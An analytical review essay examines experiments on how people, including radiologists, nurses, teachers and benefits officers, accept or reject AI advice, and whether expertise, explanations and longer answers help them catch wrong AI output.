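Following a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it means accepting some of its errors. Experiments that plant wrong answers measure the cost of this policy much better than its benefits. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to an AI can be the best choice, and their results show how inaccurate an AI could be and still help. Suppose it is right on a share $q$ of the puzzles and people use it as they did in the first experiment. Their accuracy, as a percentage, is then

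$$71q + 31.5(1-q)$$

When $q$ is about 0.36, this equals the 46% that people scored alone. People would therefore have done no worse with an AI that got six puzzles in ten wrong. The AI in the experiment was right about half the time and raised overall accuracy from 46% to 51%. The six-in-ten estimate assumes people would treat a better or worse AI the same way, which is plausible only if they can't tell the difference.

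Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments to meet the objection that following an AI can be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They argue that this can't explain their results, because their AI was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know this. When the researchers tried the same questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest question. A participant used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. The experiments show that people failed to notice the errors, which is worrying, but they don't show that following the AI was unreasonable given what people knew.

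The design is also limited because the researchers had to use a weak model and a narrow kind of question to get an AI that fails reliably. They acknowledge that "I don't know" answers may not decline as much when the AI is usually right.

Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback are better evidence against the objection, because participants could see the AI's record. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the AI get all four of its answers wrong still accepted its next answer 61% of the time, when about 40% would have switched by chance. Even that might be reasonable for someone who began with a high opinion of AI. If their earlier experience was equivalent to seeing AI get nine out of ten answers right, four more errors would bring the record to nine out of fourteen, or 64%, which is still better than guessing.

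The participants' ratings count against this defence. At the end of the experiment, they gave the unhelpful AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was wrong. They relied on it much more than they trusted it, which is the best evidence in these experiments that people defer more than they themselves think is justified. However, few real chatbots are wrong four times in a row on questions with two possible answers.

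People who could earn money for accuracy also rejected more wrong answers, so some of those who accepted them could have done better by trying harder. They weren't necessarily complacent, because it can be right to check less when little is at stake. The payments were only 10 or 20 cents per question, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. None of these experiments can show how carefully people check an answer when a mistake would cost someone a disability payment.

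### Rejecting right answers

A decade ago, researchers were also concerned about the opposite mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people wrongly avoid using an algorithm after seeing it err. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's. Research on advice in general also shows that people often rely on it too little. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's view, when averaging the two views would be more accurate.

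Jones and colleagues' results suggest how people can show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Reliance on AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when people learned of its mistakes. In their fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, an AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90% of people in the fifth, while one that had been right in only two persuaded 55%. People may start out appreciating an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail, a change that experiments without feedback would miss.

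That drop is under-reliance only if the AI is still more accurate than the person. Participants got about half of these questions right by themselves, so ignoring an AI with the same accuracy would have done little harm to their scores.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 experienced quiz players working with AI teammates relied on them too little more often than too much. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to benefit from a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. They were especially likely to stay wrong when one of the AI systems agreed with their wrong answer. These players knew the game well, and answering first may have made them less likely to follow the AI, which is the purpose of cognitive forcing.

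The more common error was different when the same players, in the same tournament, had to decide whether to let an AI answer by itself. They could mute the AI for the rest of a game, and 73% of the time they did so later than would have been best. Muting too early was less common but tended to miss the best moment by more.

How often people accept wrong answers also depends on how often the AI is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected about 7% of its right answers and accepted 80% of its wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with other chatbots, the numbers per 100 answers would be as follows.

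| AI's accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 16 |
| 92% | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 7 | 4 |

With a very accurate AI, under-reliance (rejecting right answers) can therefore be the more common error, even if people accept most of the AI's mistakes. People might reject fewer right answers if they knew the AI was 95% accurate, which would shift the balance back towards over-reliance. The more common error also isn't always the more harmful one. An officer who rejects a sound recommendation after reading the file may lose only a few minutes, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim may leave the claimant without money.

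People also make mistakes because they don't consult the chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot had the right answer. They had consulted it and rejected its answer on only about 4% of the puzzles, so most of these errors came from never opening it. Not opening the chatbot doesn't count as under-reliance as defined here, because people didn't see its advice.

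### Why the rates differ so much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may rely too heavily on AI and accept its mistakes, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Some of these effects are small. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, which was right for 40 faces and wrong for the other 40. Some participants believed the guidance came from AI, and others believed it came from people. Among those who believed it came from AI, answers matched the guidance on an average of 30.5 faces when it was right and 17.9 when it was wrong.

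Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was right. But someone who ignored it would show the same pattern. People without guidance judge about 67% of such faces correctly, so they would agree with right guidance on about 27 faces out of 40 and with wrong guidance on about 13. Most of the 45% acceptance rate for wrong guidance was therefore coincidence. The guidance seems to have changed only four or five answers in each set of 40. It moved people towards right and wrong answers about equally, so their overall accuracy stayed near 67%.

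The guidance may have had a weak influence partly because it was only a short prediction. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a single line stating an answer persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The participants given the guidance could also look at the face and judge for themselves, which is harder to do with an unfamiliar physics question.

Whether people think the advice comes from an AI seems to matter less. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between guidance labelled as AI and as human. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI advisors did beat human ones. They won over 83% of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors. But the participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, and the AI's messages were about four times as long and used much more mathematics. The advantage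 may therefore have come from how the AI argued. (A later section looks at explanations and length.)

Some people are also more easily misled than others. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. Pearson and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they had AI guidance, but not when they had human guidance. These are correlations, so they can't show that making people more sceptical would improve their judgment.

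People's own reports are a poor measure of how much they rely on AI. In Pearson and colleagues' study, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. The same caution applies to a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. They may well be right, but putting in less effort can be sensible, and the survey can't show how many wrong answers they accepted.

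## Does expertise protect professionals from wrong AI advice?

Most people in the chatbot experiments had no special knowledge of the questions. Radiologists, nurses and experienced benefits officers know their subject, and regulators rely on people like them to catch AI mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. In most experiments with professionals, experience reduces the damage from wrong advice but doesn't prevent it. Some professionals instead dismiss AI advice after barely looking at it.

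### Radiologists

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

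| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestions were wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups were about equally accurate. A hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that its inexperienced radiologists read mammograms as well as its very experienced ones.

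The table exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided reading. If the very experienced radiologists would have got 70% right by themselves, right suggestions added 12 points and wrong ones subtracted 24. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the percentages to hospitals, since the AI was simulated. Real tools should be wrong less often than three times in ten, which could make radiologists less wary of them than these participants were.

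AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases analysed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it. These extra misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when their computer did not alert them to an event.

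Eye tracking showed that readers examined the cancers the tool missed only slightly less closely when they used it. Their gaze settled 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each pause was about 4% shorter with the tool. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain a 32-point drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at a suspicious area and been reassured because the tool hadn't flagged it.

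False flags did not cause similar harm. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool wrongly flagged something, readers correctly cleared the scan 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. In one of these cases, the tool gave its three flags suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something in that scan without the tool, but only two did with it, so the low scores may have reassured them.

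Experience may protect radiologists from false alarms in particular. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. For scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that novices were the most likely to follow the system when it overstated how worrying a scan was.

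A false flag is easier for an expert to handle than a missed finding because it marks a place to check. One of the false aneurysms was a harmless widening where an artery branches, which an experienced reader can recognise. But nothing on the screen marks a tumour the AI has missed, so the expert has to search the whole image as if the tool weren't there. The benefits officer has the same problem with page 131. These studies are small, however, and AuntMinnie doesn't give separate results for more and less experienced readers.

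AI advice may also displace other knowledge experts have. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, radiologists made less use of a patient's clinical history when they also saw an AI's prediction from the image. Some of this is reasonable, because the history adds less when the image is more informative. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as a statistical model of ideal weighting could justify. The loss appeared in every group except the most skilled. The radiologists didn't seem to make less effort, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. A benefits officer could similarly work hard on a claim and still give too little thought to the claimant's operation in March, because the AI's summary is about how far he can walk.

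### Doctors and nurses

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

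Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the reasoning. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. First-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14.4-point overall difference in first-choice diagnoses would have been about 29 points on the other three. The physicians would still have been right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. So they rejected or ignored many of the errors, but not enough to work safely with a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

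The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No participant worked without AI either, so it's unclear whether a chatbot with this many errors is worse than no chatbot.

The largest of these medical studies involved mainly students. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at vital signs and test results for ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. Participants did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who turned out to be emergencies.

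*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% means that participants were more concerned about the patients who were safe than about the emergency patients. Suppose that people without AI rate their concern for emergency patients 4 points higher than for the others. A 50% improvement widens this gap to 6 points, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that the others are rated 0.8 points higher.

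Without the AI, participants found it easy to judge some of the cases that the AI struggled with, so they had the knowledge to do better. Yet they misjudged those same patients after seeing its misleading predictions. The researchers conclude that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, and that it had changed how they thought about the patients. The researchers see no sign that participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

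An average could hide this problem. If every prediction were either accurate, with a typical gain of 60%, or misleading, with a typical loss of 108%, the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital might therefore measure an overall benefit while its nurses missed emergencies they would have caught without the AI.

The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to establish whether experienced nurses resist misleading predictions better than students do. The researchers say that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes.

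### Teachers

These medical experiments don't show whether professionals followed the advice because it came from an AI or would have followed a colleague's advice just as readily. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that another person had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers could then change the mark.

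The sample was 1,339 working teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals. In the version of the task it describes, the work deserved eight marks but had received five, and the teachers could see everything they needed to spot the mistake. In other versions, the mark was too high.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI had given that mark. When the original mark was too generous, thinking it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

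The 22% is how much larger the average error was when teachers thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had marked the work, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. If they left the work 1 mark too low on average when they thought a colleague had marked it, they left it 1.22 marks too low when they thought an AI had. About four fifths of the error would therefore have occurred even with the colleague label. The AI label made the problem worse, but most of the error came from the difficulty of correcting any mark that had already been given.

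Teachers attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI when it was harsh, and these beliefs statistically accounted for over half of the label's effect. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that people interpret strictness as competence. Yet Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers said they distrusted AI, so a survey of their trust would have done little to predict their behavior.

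If benefits officers reacted the same way, they would correct a wrong refusal less thoroughly when it came from an AI, but would treat a wrong approval the same whatever its source. Nobody has shown that the marking result applies to benefits claims. Pearson and colleagues found no difference between AI and human labels when people judged faces, so the label's effect varies between tasks.

### When experts set AI advice aside

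Outside the laboratory, experts may give AI advice hardly any weight. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at an American hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. Three departments used AI tools to detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer or estimate children's bone age. Published studies had found each tool about as accurate as radiologists at its task. The radiologists had to form their own opinion before opening the AI's result. The results differed from their opinions in most cases and came without explanations.

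The breast radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes per patient. Their tool often marked areas they had already judged normal, and they usually glanced at these and moved on. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They had learned to expect false alarms, much like doctors who override most drug alerts.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the lung radiologists were also overworked but did use their tool. When it marked a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices and compared the scan with earlier ones. In one case the tool marked three unexpected spots, and the radiologist accepted two and rejected one. These radiologists worried about missing small growths hidden behind ribs, and they had seen the tool find some they had overlooked.

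The bone-age radiologists could do much less to check an AI result. They had a single x-ray of a hand and a textbook with one picture for each year of age, while the tool gave answers to the month, such as "11 years 8 months". When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same images again, learned nothing new and usually kept their own answer.

The break-even formula for checking helps explain these differences. A lung radiologist could usually settle a disagreement by examining the scan further, but a second look at the hand x-ray settled very little. The breast radiologists might have learned something by investigating, but that would have left less time for other patients.

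It isn't clear that any of this was under-reliance, because Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't follow the patients long enough to find out whether the radiologists or the AI had been right. In one case, a breast radiologist recalled a patient for an area the AI hadn't marked, and a week later a colleague looked at the new images and judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided the extra tests if the first radiologist had followed the AI. But a radiologist who always deferred to the AI when it marked nothing would miss the cancers it missed, as many of Chen's readers did.

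Forming an opinion first may also have kept the radiologists from deferring to the AI. A later section covers rules that require this, and systems that withhold advice on some cases.

### What kind of experience helps?

An experienced professional may know the subject, know about AI or simply be confident. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined knowledge of AI and confidence in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

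People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
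| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. However, the percentages include changes to both right and wrong answers, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more over-reliance. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so there is also little data at the high end of the knowledge scale.

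A separate analysis is better evidence that knowing about AI helps. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those with little background in AI made changes after AI advice that were improvements about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot. The people with more background seem to have been better at choosing which advice to take. But the researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI at random, so this group may also have differed in other ways, such as being better at spotting visual details.

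Confident people were less willing to take advice from an AI. Those who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. When the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively trained, people changed their answers about 24% of the time whatever their practice score. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because participants saw their results, but it could also reflect skill. Luck probably affected the scores more than skill did, since the average was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, and scores varied only slightly more than guesses would. Many of those with perfect scores had therefore gained confidence without being much better at the task, and that confidence would have made them resist good AI advice as well as bad.

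Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about trained analysts. But the studies of professionals also give reason to doubt that general knowledge of AI is enough. The physicians in Pakistan had taken an AI course and still did worse when given flawed recommendations. Among the Greek teachers, those least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark included the most confident with technology, younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. The teacher findings are correlations, but they count against choosing people to oversee AI based on their enthusiasm or qualifications.

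Knowing enough to check the particular answer seems to matter more than general experience. Jones and colleagues' participants were better at spotting false arguments when they felt sure of their own answer to the question. An officer with twenty years of experience may similarly catch a mistake about back injuries but accept one about a rare disease.

### Does using AI erode skill?

Professionals who lose expertise also lose any protection it gives them against wrong AI advice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, covering 1,443 patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that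 can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, from HMP Global Learning Network, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In a comment published with the study and quoted by Scimex, other researchers called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, or loss of skill.

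That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The study had no comparison group of centres that didn't adopt AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every difference in patients or workload. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a drop of roughly 20% in doctors' ability to detect adenomas, but the figure is a drop in how often they found any.

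Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to a system that points out polyps, and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be complacency, which a reminder or a few days without AI might fix, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Testing the doctors again after a period without AI would help to distinguish the two.

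Not all of the evidence points towards deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors seemed to learn from using AI in colonoscopy over the long term. AI could plausibly build or erode skill, depending on how people use it. Doctors who search first and then see what the AI found get feedback on what they missed, but they get less practice at searching if they wait for its flags. Similarly, an officer who reads the file before the AI's summary keeps practising the skill needed to catch its mistakes.

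## Do explanations, sources and longer answers help people judge an AI's output?

In many experiments, showing people more information alongside an AI's answer has made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. An officer who has to catch a benefits system's mistakes might want to see how it reached a recommendation, which pages it used and how likely the recommendation is to be right. European data protection law also reflects the hope that such information helps, since it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

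### A transparent model and its large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. The people with a model all saw essentially the same predictions, but some also saw the calculation behind them, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

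The last flat in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the calculation could have spotted this error, yet their own estimates were closer to the model's excessive price than were those of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same result.

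Two further experiments led Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to suspect information overload. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, seeing its calculation no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the calculation again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but the gap essentially disappeared when people were warned. The calculation may therefore have distracted people from the odd flat unless they had already looked at it closely or been warned about it.

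Part of the original gap may have arisen because the first two experiments asked people to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the simpler calculation guessed well, so they already had a high number in mind when they estimated the strange flat's price. But the gap remained in the last experiment, which left out the guessing, so the guessing can't fully explain it.

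Even so, "low contrast" seems a better description than "overload", since three bathrooms stand out less beside a calculation that already includes them. In the last experiment, the calculation used only two facts about the flat, which take seconds to read. In the earlier experiments, showing eight weights instead of two had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake, although more numbers should have overloaded them more. People who saw the eight-weight calculation did make the least accurate estimates for ordinary flats, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back over their data.

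Seeing the calculation didn't reduce under-reliance either. On ordinary flats, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its predictions, but those shown a simple model's calculation followed its predictions no more closely than those shown only a complex model's predictions. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the simple model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

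### Trust after a disappointing grade

The effect of more information on trust may depend on whether people like the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who marked one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or lenient markers. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation and the raw marks. The table shows the students' average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

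| What students saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, the explanation restored some trust, but the raw marks undid the gain. Students who got roughly the grade they expected showed no clear response to either. Kizilcec suggests that trust rises and then falls as transparency increases, which would be another inverted U.

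The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since the experiment compared only three levels of transparency, with 30 to 39 students at each. The raw marks were also a different kind of information from the explanation, so the drop in trust may have little to do with the amount of information. The marks may have confused students, who reported understanding the system less well when they saw them, or reminded students of a result they thought unfair. The experiment also didn't test whether the grades deserved trust. The explanation helped students accept low grades, and it would probably have done so just as well if the grades had been wrong.

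A randomised trial with AI graders, *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), also had mixed results. Students who received more information about the grader thought it more accurate, but were no more willing to have it mark their homework or exams. So it is too simple to say that showing people more either lowers or raises their trust. More information helps the benefits office only if it leads people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

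### Explanations that persuade either way

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with earlier evidence that people make better decisions when an AI explains its answers. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87%. When the AI is more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that makes no sense.

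Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, a short argument.

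On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation left them at 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have changed people's criterion for accepting an answer more than their ability to tell good answers from bad.

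On book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and they found out after each one whether they had been right, so they may have learned to be wary. On the other tasks, highlighting chosen by a human expert worked no better than the AI's own. Bansal and colleagues also presented the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

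In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, a more recent experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why explanations persuade people. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers had altered the AI's data so that it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. On average, people changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in twelve and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

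People who found the AI more transparent followed its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with either belief tended to accept more wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause over-reliance by building trust and shifting responsibility to the AI.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. Participants were randomly chosen to see explanations, and those who saw them rated the AI as more transparent. But the correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.1, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The rest of the argument relies on participants' ratings, which were not randomly assigned. Someone who likes AI may rate it as clear, competent and responsible, and also follow its advice, even if the explanation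 caused neither.

People seem to value reasons for their own sake. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisors on everyday moral dilemmas. They most often wanted to ask the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, choosing it 40% of the time. The dilemmas had no right answer, so this may reflect a healthy interest in other views. But it suggests that appealing to people's values can attract them to a recommendation they wouldn't have expected to like.

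### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading a paragraph that explains the answer to a reading question can take as much effort as reading the passage itself. People then either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked, so the explanation makes little difference.

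To test this, they gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that named the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In a small 10-by-10 maze, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong exits, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in a 25-by-25 maze either. In a 50-by-50 maze, where solving the maze was hard but following a line was still fairly easy, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

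In further experiments, a drawn route reduced over-reliance more than a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn more money for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

Their principle is that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out. This accounts for most of the results above. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether those words are typical of it. A list of the features that influenced an AI's estimate of a car's value doesn't show what the car is worth. Seeing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom helps only someone who has already noticed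 that the flat has too many bathrooms.

In the mazes, every wrong answer also came with a visible error, which isn't true of most explanations. A chatbot can argue fluently and consistently for a false conclusion without making any error the reader can see. To be useful, an explanation therefore has to make checking quick and mistakes easy to spot. Both lower the break-even error rate, above which a check saves more time than it takes.

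Suppose again that a missed error wastes 100 minutes and the benefits system can give the officer different kinds of explanation. The times and catch rates are invented.

| What the system shows | Time to check | Errors caught | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 2 minutes | 80% | 2.5% |
| Recommendation and three paragraphs of reasons | 3 minutes | 80% | 3.8% |
| Links to every passage about walking, with dates | 30 seconds | 80% | 0.6% |
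| A link to the one passage that supports the recommendation | 30 seconds | 10% | 5% |

The paragraphs of reasons make checking less worthwhile because they take time to read and reveal nothing new. Links to every passage about walking make checking worthwhile even when the system is very accurate, because the officer would see the physiotherapist's letter on page 131 beside the older report that the man could walk 200 metres. The single link is just as quick to follow, but it leads only to the older report. The officer would see that the report gives that distance and refuse the claim with more confidence.

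In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical can strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that get people to verify answers for themselves.

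### Longer answers and unopened sources

Chatbots usually explain themselves in prose, so people may treat the amount of prose as a sign of quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) tested this. It compared people's confidence in a language model's answers, after reading the model's explanations, with the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. If the model's confidence in an answer is 60% and readers' confidence is 80%, the calibration gap is 20 points.

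Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This resembles the older finding that more data can make experts more confident without making them more accurate, except that the extra words don't have to contain new facts. Length may also partly explain why a conversation with an AI persuaded more of Jones and colleagues' participants than a single line did, although the two also differ in other ways.

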